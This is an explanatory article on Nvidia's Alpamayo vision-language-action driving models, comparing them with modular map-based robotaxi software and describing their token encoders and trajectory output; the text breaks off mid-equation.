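# Nvidia Alpamayo: a driving model that explains its decisions, and its place in robotaxis

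## What is Alpamayo, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Alpamayo is a family of AI models for self-driving vehicles, made by the American chip company Nvidia. An Alpamayo model takes in video from a car's cameras and produces a path for the car to follow, with a short text giving the reason for it. Nvidia described the first model in a research paper in October 2025 and has since released several more, all as files that developers can download and adapt. The models are meant for robotaxis and other driverless vehicles, and especially for the rare situations that give such vehicles the most trouble.

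In the example from Nvidia's tutorial for the first release, a car in a construction zone is passing traffic cones that stick out into its lane. The model receives four frames from each of four cameras (left, right, front wide-angle and front telephoto), for a total of sixteen images covering 0.4 seconds, plus a record of the car's own recent motion. It outputs the text "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones" and a predicted path.

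Engineers call the car that the model controls the ego vehicle, and its planned path the trajectory. In Alpamayo, a trajectory is a list of 64 future positions, one for every tenth of a second up to 6.4 seconds ahead, each with the direction the car should be facing at that moment. At 50 km/h, the trajectory covers about 89 metres. Separate control software turns it into steering and braking. A user can ask for several trajectories from the same sixteen images, with their reasoning texts, and compare them.

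The technology comes from the same line of work as chatbots. A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and writes text in reply. Someone can show it a photograph of a junction, for example, and ask which car should go first. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, also puts out actions. For a factory robot those might be arm movements; for Alpamayo the action is the trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on the first model, describes a sequence of camera images, the car's past motion, the reasoning text and then the trajectory, in which each item can draw on all those before it. The trajectory can therefore draw on the reasoning text, but only experiments can establish whether it really depends on the stated reason.

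### Why rare situations are the hard part

Nvidia's researchers present the model as a step towards Level 4 automation on the 0-to-5 scale maintained by SAE International, an engineering association. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while a human watches the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a human has to take over when prompted. Level 4 cars, including robotaxis with an empty driver's seat, drive themselves within set conditions, such as one city in reasonable weather, and need no human ready to take over.

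When a Level 2 system meets something it cannot handle, an attentive driver deals with it, but a Level 4 car has to deal with it alone, even if that only means stopping somewhere safe. When Nvidia released its largest Alpamayo model in August 2026, it said the hardest problems for robotaxis were complicated events outside everyday driving, which engineers struggle to foresee or collect examples of.

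These events are usually called the long tail, meaning the many kinds of road situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter for safety. An invented example shows why the problem is so hard to solve. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and each occurs once in 10 million kilometres of driving. A car will then meet one about every 1,000 kilometres, and a fleet of 1,000 taxis, each covering 200 kilometres a day, will meet about 200 every day.

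Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet about the family, reports that the first model was trained on 80,000 hours of driving. At an average of 40 km/h (again an assumption), this comes to 3.2 million kilometres, in which any given kind of odd situation would appear 0.32 times on average. Nearly three-quarters of the 10,000 kinds would not appear at all. The roughly 115,000 hours behind the newer Alpamayo 2 Super would still miss about 63% of them. Recording more ordinary driving fills these gaps slowly. A company can fill them faster by searching for unusual clips, and Nvidia offers its models as a tool for doing so.

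The gaps matter because most driving networks learn by imitation. Engineers train the network on many recorded moments of human driving, each of which pairs camera images with the path the driver then took. Training adjusts the network so that, on average across these moments, it assigns a higher probability to the human's path given the images. This method doesn't require engineers to write driving rules, and it works well in situations that are common in the recordings.

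Training on recorded driving gives little guidance in rare situations, partly because the network is scored on its average performance across all recordings. If one recording in 100,000 shows a flooded lane, it counts for only one hundred-thousandth of that average. A network that would drive straight into the water scores almost as well as one that would stop, so training does little to teach it to stop. Nvidia's researchers describe this problem as sparse supervision in the long tail.

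They also blame a limited grasp of cause and effect, which is a problem even where examples exist. A recorded path shows what the driver did but not why. Suppose the human in the construction zone drifted half a metre to the left, with cones, a parked lorry, a worker in a bright jacket and a car ahead that had just drifted left all in view. Any of these could have prompted the move, and the recorded positions fit each explanation equally well. A network that has learned to copy the car in front will match the human only when there is a car in front. More recordings help only if they include scenes where some of these cues appear without the others.

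The researchers direct this criticism at end-to-end systems, in which a single trained network turns sensor input into motion, rather than at older modular software with separately engineered parts for perception, prediction and planning. They keep the single network but add written reasons to its training examples. Alongside the recorded path, each example includes a text that links the driver's decision to its cause in the scene, in this case the cones rather than the lorry. Nvidia calls this format Chain of Causation.

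The researchers hope that having the model state its reasons will help in situations that no recording contains, because a reason can apply to more situations than a recorded path. "Something sticks into the lane, so move away from it" applies to a fallen ladder as well as to cones, while the exact curve that one driver took around one row of cones applies to very little. *Alpamayo-R1* also points to language models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which often give better answers when they write out intermediate steps first, and the researchers expect a similar gain in driving. They add that engineers can read the text, software might check it against the planned path while the car is moving, and a training process can score it.

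An obvious weakness is that the network must recognise the ladder, or at least an obstacle, before it can write anything correct about it. It learned to write reasons from examples, which are scarce for rare situations, just as the example paths are. Nvidia also claims both that the reasoning improves the driving and that it gives people a true account of the driving, but either claim could hold without the other.

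### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Driving models are evaluated with two kinds of test, which can give conflicting results. An open-loop test compares the model's predicted paths with a recorded human drive. The tutorial's construction scene is a small example, plotting the model's path beside the human's. Because the drive has already been recorded, the model's output does not affect what happens next. Nvidia's usual open-loop measure, minADE6, lets the model propose six paths and reports the average distance in metres between the human's path and the closest of the six. The model is allowed six because there is often more than one sensible path. If the human passed an obstacle on the left, for example, passing on the right may also have been reasonable.

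In a closed-loop test, the model's choices move the car and so change what the cameras see next. Drives on real roads are closed-loop, as are drives in a simulator such as AlpaSim, which Nvidia released with the first Alpamayo models. AlpaSim starts from a three-dimensional reconstruction of a real street scene. One program draws what the cameras would see, the driving model returns a trajectory, and other programs work out how the car and the surrounding traffic move. The first program then draws the view from the car's new position, and the cycle repeats until the scene ends. Nvidia initially supplied about 900 such scenes, each 20 seconds long.

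Open-loop tests can miss the consequences of a small steering error. If a predicted path points one degree too far to the right, it ends up about 1.6 metres off after 6.4 seconds at 50 km/h. The average error over the whole path is about 0.8 metres, which looks small, but a car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.8 metres to spare on each side. On the road, the model would have to correct the drift from a position that careful human drivers rarely got into and that its training data therefore barely cover, which makes further errors more likely. Open-loop tests cannot detect this mismatch between the training situations and those the model gets itself into, which researchers call covariate shift.

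When Nvidia launched the Alpamayo family, Marco Pavone, who directs the company's research on autonomous vehicles, concluded that open-loop evaluation is no longer enough for models of this kind. Testing in simulation raises the question of how closely the simulation resembles the road. In work it calls Sim2Val, Nvidia found that adding AlpaSim drives to its evaluations cut the variance of key real-world measurements by up to 83%. That could hardly happen if simulated and real results were unrelated. The result is weaker evidence about the long tail of rare situations, where there are few real drives to compare with.

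### Names and dates

The first model has had three names in less than a year. It was Alpamayo-R1 in the paper, became Alpamayo 1 in January 2026 and was later renamed Alpamayo 1 Nano. Its download page still uses the original name. Nvidia publishes a data sheet, called a model card, with each set of weights (the learned numbers that make up a network). The cards for Alpamayo 1, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 Super list the weights' release dates.

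| Date | Name | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Alpamayo-R1 | Nvidia publishes the paper |
| 3 December 2025 | Alpamayo-R1 | Open release of a version with 10 billion parameters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models |
| 5 January 2026 | Alpamayo 1 | New name for the same model, at the CES trade show |
| 16 March 2026 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Announcement; weights follow on 19 March (10 billion parameters) |
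| 31 May 2026 | Alpamayo 2 Super | Announcement at Nvidia's GTC conference in Taipei |
| 4 August 2026 | Alpamayo 2 Super | Release of the weights (34 billion parameters) |
| 21 October 2026 | Alpamayo 2 Edge | Introduction at GTC Berlin (2 billion parameters) |
| 3 December 2026 | Alpamayo 2 Edge for robotics | Variant for humanoids and other robots (2 billion parameters) |

For months, including in its August fact sheet, Nvidia described every Alpamayo model as a teacher, a large network that stays in the data centre and whose output helps to train a smaller student model for the car. That changed in October, when *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a compact model that goes directly into vehicles. According to Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), this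 model saves computing time in routine driving by writing out its reasoning only when the situation calls for it, so the newest driving model does not give a reason for every path it plans. Nvidia (2026) trained the December variant for use outside cars, to follow spoken-style instructions through homes, offices and parks.

### Models, tools and the Alpamayo Stack

Nvidia uses the name Alpamayo for three things. The open models are the downloadable networks in the table, which developers can run, retrain or use as teachers for other models. The development tools are software and data that Nvidia publishes to accompany those networks, including AlpaSim, its companion AlpaGym for training models by trial and reward in simulation, a program that writes reasoning labels for driving clips, and about 1,700 hours of recorded driving. The Alpamayo Stack is Nvidia's complete driving software for vehicles,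 which carmakers can combine with the company's Hyperion computers and sensors or replace with their own code, as Potter explains in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*.

Nvidia has done little to distinguish Alpamayo from its self-driving stack. The August fact sheet lists confusing the two as a common mistake, but Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Solutions* page calls Alpamayo "reasoning-based driving software". By October, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 was reporting in *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026) that Volvo Cars and the ride-hailing company Bolt had chosen the Alpamayo Stack.

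Nvidia's published benchmark scores for Alpamayo are for the open models. The software in a vehicle includes more than the model. Turing Post, a technology newsletter, reports Nvidia's Ali Kani as describing a learned Alpamayo side that runs next to a conventional safety system with explicit guardrails. A downloaded model's score, good or bad, therefore does not transfer directly to a car. Download counts are also a poor guide to what is on the road. The family had passed 600,000 downloads by August 2026, but Pavone has warned against treating downloads as confirmed production use. The robotaxis that Nvidia (2026) announced with Uber for 28 markets by 2028 are meant to run its full driving software, which is a much larger undertaking than publishing a model.

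## How does it differ from driving software built on perception modules and detailed maps?

The older way to build a self-driving car is to divide the work among separate programs, or modules, each of which passes a summary to the next. One module works out where the car is, another finds the objects around it, another predicts where those objects will go, and the last plans a path. Engineers can test each module separately, but the planner cannot use any information that an earlier module left out of its summary.

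### From map to path, one module at a time

A modular car usually relies on a high-definition map, a three-dimensional record of the positions of lane edges, kerbs, stop lines and traffic lights, accurate to within centimetres. Satellite positioning alone can be off by several metres, enough to place the car in the wrong lane, so the software also compares sensor measurements with the map. Many cars use lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. The localisation module shifts the measured points over the map until walls and kerbs line up. It then passes on the car's position and heading, along with map data for that spot, such as the speed limit and which traffic light applies to which lane.

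This goes wrong when the road has changed since the last survey. Suppose a road crew shifts the lanes 1.5 metres to the left and paints temporary lines. The walls and kerbs still match the map, so the module reports the car's position correctly and with high confidence. But the lane centre it passes on is 1.5 metres too far right, and a car that followed it would straddle the new line. Engineers can add a program that detects painted lines and compares them with the map, but they have to decide which source to trust when the two disagree.

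The perception module turns the sensor data into a list of objects. A typical entry has a category (car, cyclist, pedestrian, cone), a three-dimensional box, a speed and direction, and an identity number for tracking the object over time. The list is short enough for other programs to process quickly and for people to check, but it omits most of what was in the picture. A pedestrian looking at a phone and one looking at the car get the same entry, unless engineers have added a field for where people are looking.

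Objects that fit no category well can lead to serious errors. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. Common safeguards include a catch-all category for unknown obstacles and a grid that marks any space containing something solid. These let a car avoid a fallen wardrobe without a category for wardrobes, though it may also brake hard for a drifting plastic bag.

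The prediction module gives each tracked object several possible paths, each with a probability, such as a 70% chance that a cyclist goes straight and a 30% chance that she turns left. If she signals with her arm, the module can use that only if the object list has a field for arm signals. Other drivers also react to the car itself. Whether a driver in the next lane makes room depends partly on whether the car starts to merge, but the simplest modular design predicts everyone else's movements before it plans the car's own.

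The planner then searches for the path that scores best on a formula written by engineers. The formula rewards progress, penalises hard braking, and sets very large penalties for coming close to a listed object or crossing a stop line on red. The path that scores best for the summary the planner received may still be wrong for the actual street.

### One network from sensors to motion

An end-to-end system removes the hand-designed summaries. Training uses the error in the final path to adjust every layer of its single network, including the layers that process the images. Engineers usually train a separate object detector to find as many objects as possible, so training may penalize it as much for missing a parked car far down a side street as for missing one straight ahead. An end-to-end network is penalized for missing an object only to the extent that the miss makes its path worse.

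The network can also pass along cues that nobody has named. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, described one Tesla that waited for chickens about to cross the road and another that drove round geese that were just standing there. A category for "bird that wants to cross" would be hard to write, and an end-to-end network doesn't need one.

The drawback is that engineers cannot easily tell what happens inside the network. If the car runs a red light, they have no object list to show whether the network missed the light, matched it to the wrong lane, or detected it but gave it too little weight. To fix the fault, they usually have to change the training and then retest all of the driving, because training that fixes one fault can introduce another.

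Alpamayo adds a written reason to this design, and a little notation shows how its text differs from a module's summary. Let *o* stand for the camera images and the car's recent motion, *r* for the reasoning text and τ for the trajectory. A plain end-to-end network learns p(τ | *o*), the probability of each trajectory given the input. *Alpamayo-R1* puts the text in between:

p(*r*, τ | *o*) = p(*r* | *o*) × p(τ | *o*, *r*)

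The last term contains both *o* and *r*, so the trajectory can depend on the images as well as the text. If the text leaves out a child at the kerb, the path can still respond to the child, whereas a modular planner can't respond to a child missing from its object list. But because the network can produce a path from the images alone, it can also produce one that depends little on its stated reason.

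In its fact sheet, Nvidia (2026) suggests that the text can restore some of the fault-finding that modules allow, because it helps engineers tell whether an error came from perception, reasoning or producing the action. If a car ran a red light after the model wrote "Keep speed because the light is green", they would check perception first. The reliability of this diagnosis depends on how closely the text is linked to the path the model produces.

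### Driving without a high-definition map

The fact sheet lists only camera video, the car's recent motion, and text (such as a command or route guidance) as inputs to the Alpamayo models. It doesn't list high-definition maps or lidar, although 298,326 of the 306,152 clips in Nvidia's published driving dataset include lidar recordings.

A driving model that doesn't need a detailed map is easier to take to a new city, because nobody has to survey the streets first or keep the survey up to date. If a road crew moves the lanes, there is no outdated map to conflict with the new markings. The model still has to handle local signs and driving customs that its training data may barely cover.

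A map also works as a memory. The first Alpamayo model's images cover only 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels less than six metres, so they do not include a speed-limit sign that the car passed ten seconds earlier. They also do not show a traffic light hidden behind a lorry, but a high-definition map would give the light's position. Unless the text input or other software supplies such facts, the network has to infer them from how the road looks. Nvidia's paper *Alpamayo-R1* names maps, lane geometry and traffic rules as structure that researchers neglect when they treat driving purely as a language problem.

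### A road worker waves cars through a red light

Suppose a car is first in the queue at a red light, in a place where road workers can legally overrule the light. Cones close off the right side of its lane, and beside them a worker in a bright jacket has stopped the cross traffic and is waving the queue through. A careful human driver would move off slowly, keep to the left of the cones and watch the worker for a new signal.

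In a modular car, localisation works normally, and the map shows that the red light applies to this lane. The perception module detects a red light, eleven cones and a pedestrian standing still. The prediction module estimates some chance that the pedestrian will step into the road. The planner has a rule for red lights, so the car waits. Nobody gets hurt, but the car blocks the road until the light changes or a remote operator steps in, and impatient drivers may try to pass it through the roadworks.

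To handle people directing traffic better, engineers need to build a gesture recogniser that detects when someone is signalling the car to proceed, a test of whether that person has the authority to direct traffic, and a planning rule that ranks the signal above a red light. They can then measure the recogniser's error rate on thousands of clips of workers and police officers. It will still fail on signals it was not built to recognise, such as a nod or an unfamiliar movement of a torch. Making the car readier to obey a wave also raises the risk that it enters a junction because someone was waving to a friend.

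An end-to-end network needs no gesture category, since the worker's arm is already in its input. Whether it responds to the arm depends on its training, which has the same weakness here as with the flooded lane. If only one recorded red light in 5,000 came with a person waving traffic through, ignoring the arm would barely increase the network's training error. Further back in the queue, the car might get through by copying the one ahead, but here it is at the front. More dangerously, the network may have learned to associate a bright jacket and a moving arm with driving on, and may do so even when the worker is signaling it to stop.

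A model that reasons in text might write "Proceed slowly past the cones because the worker is directing traffic" and plan a matching path. Alpamayo's vision-language model learned from much more than driving recordings, so it may have learned to recognize and interpret a person directing traffic even if the driving data contain few examples. It could also misinterpret the worker's actions, or write "Stop for the red light" without mentioning the worker. Or it could write the right sentence and then plan a path that keeps the car stopped.

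The short video also makes gestures harder to read. If one beckoning movement takes about a second, 0.4 seconds of video covers less than half of it, and an arm rising to beckon may look much like an arm rising to signal stop. Running the model again a moment later captures another part of the wave, but each run starts from its own set of frames. Other software can, however, act on the model's text. If the model has written that a worker is directing traffic, a separate check could require the cross traffic to be stationary before the car enters the junction on red.

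Robotaxis already in service have trouble with scenes like this. On 20 November 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled its cars over their handling of junctions where people direct the traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered all 4,488 vehicles, which had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. This is the opposite error from waiting too long at a red light. Waymo had corrected the fault with a software update before it filed the notice.

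### The case for modules and maps

Dividing driving software into separate modules lets engineers test each one precisely. They can run a traffic-light detector on a million labelled images and measure how often it misses a red light. They can give the planner an invented list of objects, including arrangements too dangerous to stage on a real road, and check that it brakes every time. They can also write some limits as fixed rules that later training won't weaken. But the whole system can still fail even if each module tests well. Heavy rain, for example, can degrade the cameras and lidar and obscure lane markings all at once, so faults that looked independent in testing occur together.

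Maps give engineers a quick way to change how a whole fleet drives. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might drive onto flooded roads. Its interim remedy included updating the vehicles' maps, according to *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. If a network does not use a map, engineers would have to retrain it or have other software restrict where the car may go.

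Waymo's cars use detailed maps and lidar, and their safety record is the best practical argument for that approach. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Its published rates imply about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers, and 3 serious ones, compared with 58. These figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

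To calculate the 82% reduction, Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The 95% figure for serious crashes isn't adjusted this way. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covered in Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), also found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. That measure is broader because it includes crashes without injuries.

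Such figures measure a whole service rather than a software design. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate and employs remote staff who can help when a car has difficulty. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the point about remote staff in the Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). He adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles were driven by versions that differ from today's.

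### Closed freeways

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where its cars had some of their most visible failures in 2026. In six separate events in April, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said in its July recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or done both.

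Failing to recognise the construction zone is a perception fault, while putting other hazards first is a planning fault. Separate modules should make the two easier to tell apart, although the notice does not give a number for each. The Phoenix closures were planned works, so someone knew about them before the cars set out. Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned works in advance. Every affected car had the new software by 29 June.

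The incursions continued, and Rivers reports eight in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame in early November, and another tried to drive around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a department spokesperson who blamed "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working.

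Sataua reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets while still providing more than half a million rides a week on other streets. The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. By the end of November, its only fix for the closed-lane fault was to keep the cars off freeways.

A fleet can therefore have a very good average record and still fail repeatedly in one unusual kind of scene, even with lidar, detailed maps and a recent software fix aimed at that scene. This supports Nvidia's view that the long tail is the hard part, but it does not show that Alpamayo would have stayed out of the closed lanes. A camera-only model would still have needed to recognise the same signs and cones, and without a map or other outside data it would have had no advance notice of the planned works.

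### Most real systems mix the designs

Waymo has replaced its chain of small hand-written modules with a large learned model, which it described in a December 2025 blog post. Sensor data goes to two networks. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The other, a vision-language model trained with the help of Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. Both feed a third network that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car, and a separate layer checks those paths. Waymo can train the connected networks together, as in an end-to-end system, but the model also represents objects and road layouts explicitly so that engineers can inspect them.

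Waymo has also worked on purer end-to-end designs. In 2024, its researchers published EMMA, a Gemini-based model that plans a path from camera images. They acknowledged that it could handle only a few frames, used no lidar or radar, and needed a great deal of computing. *Alpamayo-R1* cites EMMA among its predecessors and notes that a reasoning model called Poutine won Waymo's 2025 challenge for end-to-end driving from camera images.

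Tesla and the London company Wayve are closer to fully end-to-end driving. Tesla's notes for version 12 of its driving software, released widely in 2024, describe a single network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Elluswamy said in 2025 that Tesla's network takes in camera video, the car's motion and an ordinary navigation route, and that it can also produce a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings for engineers to examine. So even a network without a high-definition map gets some map information, and end-to-end training does not rule out readable intermediate results.

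Wayve has long argued for learned driving without high-definition maps. Its LINGO-2 model, presented in April 2024, paired a path with an explanation before Alpamayo did, driving on public roads while producing a running commentary.

Crash statistics cannot yet show which mixture is safest. US companies must report crashes of driverless cars but not the miles those cars drive, and according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, only Waymo supplies its mileage voluntarily. Without mileage, outsiders cannot work out a crash rate for the other companies' cars.

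Alpamayo can itself be part of a modular system. Alpamayo 2 Super outputs meta-actions, short descriptions of intended motion such as "yield" or "change lanes", which a conventional planner can take as input, according to Nvidia's fact sheet. The large model would interpret the scene, and the planner would work out the exact path using its own map, object list and fixed limits. In Nvidia's internal tests, the model's meta-actions overlapped with the reference labels by about 75% for sideways movement, 62% for speed changes and 74% for lane choice.

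In this arrangement, one part of the software again passes only a brief summary to another. At the junction with the road worker, the model might interpret the wave correctly and output "accelerate gently, steer left". The planner would receive that instruction along with a red light from its own perception module, but the meta-action would contain no information about the worker. Engineers would still have to decide when the large model's instruction may override the light.

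## How does it turn camera video into a path?

Meta-actions are an optional output. In ordinary use an Alpamayo model goes all the way to a trajectory, and *Alpamayo-R1* sets out the order of work as a single sequence:

[images, recent motion, reasoning, trajectory]

Each part depends on everything before it in the sequence, so the text cannot draw on the trajectory, which comes later. The backbone, a large vision-language model from Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason line, takes in the images and motion and writes the reasoning. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the trajectory. In Alpamayo 1.5, the backbone has 8.2 billion parameters (learned numbers) and the action expert has 2.3 billion, according to Nvidia's model card. Nvidia's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes the same two-network design, with a 32-billion-parameter backbone and an action expert of unchanged size.

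A guide for running the first model, Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1-10B (Vision-Language-Action)*, contains a complete example of the input: 16 images, 16 past positions of the car, and a line of text asking for the reasoning and then the trajectory. The positions are 0.1 seconds apart and relative to where the car is now, so the last one is zero and the oldest is 13.6 metres behind. The car covered 0.95 metres in the first interval and 0.87 metres in the last, so it slowed from about 34 to 31 km/h. The positions go back 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for the video, and because they are included, the network doesn't have to estimate the car's speed from changes in the images.

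### Sixteen images become 2,560 tokens

Language models work on tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, which the model represents as a long list of numbers. A vision encoder turns pieces of an image into the same kind of list, so the backbone can process images and words together.

Alpamayo's standard encoder divides each image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, so an image of 448 by 280 pixels contains 640 squares (32 × 20). The encoder then halves the grid in both directions, which leaves 160 tokens (16 × 10), each covering 28 by 28 pixels. Four cameras with four frames each supply sixteen images, or 2,560 tokens. The count changes with the image size. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, shrinks each camera frame to 576 by 320 pixels.

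The tokens give a coarse view of the street. The front wide-angle camera covers 120 degrees, so if the pixels divide that angle evenly, each of the 16 columns of tokens covers 7.5 degrees, or about four metres at a distance of 30 metres. The telephoto camera covers only 30 degrees, so its tokens are about one metre wide at that distance. A token's list of numbers can represent several things within its square, but it can't restore detail lost in the smaller image. At 30 metres, the hand of the road worker in the earlier example would be less than one pixel wide in the wide-angle image and about three pixels wide in the telephoto image.

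### Fewer tokens for more cameras

Each extra token adds to the backbone's computation, and with the standard encoder the token count rises in proportion to the number of cameras. A car with seven cameras needs 1,120 tokens for one moment and 4,480 for four. Much of this is repetition, since neighbouring cameras' views overlap and a street changes little in a tenth of a second. Alpamayo can use two other encoders that remove some of this repetition.

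*Efficient Multi-Camera Tokenization with Triplanes for End-to-End Driving* (Ivanovic, Saltori and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that combines the images from all the cameras into one description of the space around the car. That space extends 180 metres ahead, behind and to each side, 45 metres up and 3 metres down. A description of every small cube in it would be enormous, so the encoder instead stores three flat grids, which represent the space as viewed from above, from the side and from the front. To look up a point, the software finds where it falls on each grid and combines the three entries.

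To fill the grids, the encoder uses each camera's known position and lens to calculate where a given point should appear in that camera's image. It learns to fill them by redrawing the original camera images from the grids and correcting the differences, so nobody has to label anything. The grids have 96 cells along the road, 96 across it and 48 vertically. The cells are smaller close to the car. They are half a metre tall up to a height of 15 metres and 2.5 metres tall above that.

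The encoder then cuts each grid into patches of 8 by 8 cells and makes one token from each patch. The view from above gives 12 × 12 = 144 tokens, and the other two give 12 × 6 = 72 each:

144 + 72 + 72 = 288 tokens per moment

The result is 288 tokens, whether the car has four cameras or ten, and whatever their resolution. If all the cameras face forward, the rear halves of two grids hold nothing useful, and leaving them out reduces the total to 180 tokens, or 45 per image with four cameras. Smaller patches preserve more detail and produce 104 tokens per image.

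The triplane encoder treats each moment separately. *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Flex, which also compresses across time. Flex adds a fixed number of extra tokens, called scene tokens, to the image tokens from every camera and every moment. An eight-layer network lets all these tokens exchange information, then Flex discards the image tokens and passes only the scene tokens to the backbone. Flex learns in training to keep whatever helps predict the path, without being given camera positions or any information about three-dimensional space. In the trained model, some scene tokens responded most strongly to the place the car was heading for and others to lane markings.

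*Alpamayo-R1* compares the encoders on a four-camera setup. The figures show how the open-loop error minADE6 differs from that of the standard encoder.

| Encoder | Tokens per image | Change in minADE6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard, one image at a time | 160 | baseline |
| Triplane, smaller patches | 104 | 3% lower |
| Triplane, larger patches | 45 | 4% higher |
| Flex | 50 | 3% lower |
| Flex | 32 | 3% lower |
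| Flex | 16 | 2% lower |
| Flex | 8 | 2% lower |

Flex represents all sixteen images with 128 tokens, or eight per image. This is a twentieth of the standard number, yet the paths are slightly closer to the human driver's. Yang and colleagues cut the number of tokens from 2,880 to 900 in their own main test, which used two cameras and nine moments, and the error fell from 0.798 to 0.761 metres. One likely reason is that a network learns poorly from a very long, repetitive input. Similarly, when Ivanovic and colleagues went from four cameras to seven, the error with a standard encoder rose by 18%, even though the extra cameras showed more of the scene. The triplane model's error stayed within 2.5% of its four-camera result.

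These averages are weak evidence of how the model handles rare situations, such as a scene in which compression removes a worker's hand signal. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain too few rare cases, and that their test doesn't emphasise scenes that require side or rear cameras. The closed-loop evidence is also limited. In 75 simulated scenarios, the triplane model with larger patches left the road in 2.7% of drives and the model with the standard encoder in 4.0%, a difference of about one drive.

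*Alpamayo-R1* keeps the standard encoder for its other experiments. Its rule of thumb is to use the standard encoder for a few cameras and a short history, triplanes for more cameras and a short history, and Flex for many cameras and a long history.

### The backbone writes the reason

Nvidia trained Cosmos-Reason on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video of the physical world before adapting it to driving. On LingoQA, a public set of questions about driving scenes, Nvidia's 7-billion-parameter version scored 66.2%, compared with 62.2% for Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model of the same size. This is some evidence that the specialised training helped the model interpret street scenes, though answering questions about them is easier than driving.

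The backbone first passes all the input tokens through its layers. In each layer it computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. The query acts roughly like a search term, the key like a label, and the value like the content behind the label. To update a token, the layer compares the token's query *q* with the key *k* of each token it may draw on, and converts the matches into weights that add up to one:

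weight of token *j* = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / (sum of the same expression over all those tokens)

Here *d* is the length of the lists. The layer multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the sum to update the token. This operation, called attention, lets a token for the word "cones" draw on the image tokens that contain the cones.

Keys and values don't change once computed, so the backbone stores them in memory, in the key-value cache. It then writes the reasoning one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The new token's keys and values also go into the cache. After "Nudge to the", the word "left" might have a probability of 95% and "right" 4%. If the software picks "left", everything that follows depends on that choice, including the trajectory.

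Because the choice is random, the model can give different reasons for the same sixteen images on different runs. Developers can reduce this variation by favouring the more probable tokens. Nvidia's sample code for Alpamayo 2 Super does this moderately when generating a trajectory and much more strongly when answering a question about the scene.

### Acceleration and curvature instead of positions

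Nvidia's researchers first represented a path as a list of positions, but found that noise in the recorded positions often made training less effective. A small error in position can imply a large error in acceleration. For example, if positions are recorded every 0.1 seconds and one is two centimetres too far forward, the car appears to travel 0.2 m/s too fast just before that point and 0.2 m/s too slowly just after it. That drop of 0.4 m/s within 0.1 seconds is a deceleration of 4 m/s², so the car appears to brake hard when it didn't.

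Alpamayo instead predicts two numbers for each of the 64 steps. One is the acceleration *a*. The other is the curvature κ, which is how much the car's heading changes per metre travelled. A curvature of 0.02 per metre corresponds to a circle with a radius of 50 metres, and zero is a straight line. A simple model of motion, called the unicycle model because it treats the car as one wheel that rolls wherever it points, converts these numbers into a path. With *v* for speed, θ for heading in radians, *x* and *y* for position, Δ*t* for the 0.1-second step, and a prime for each value at the end of the step, the equations are:

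*v*′ = *v* + *a* Δ*t*

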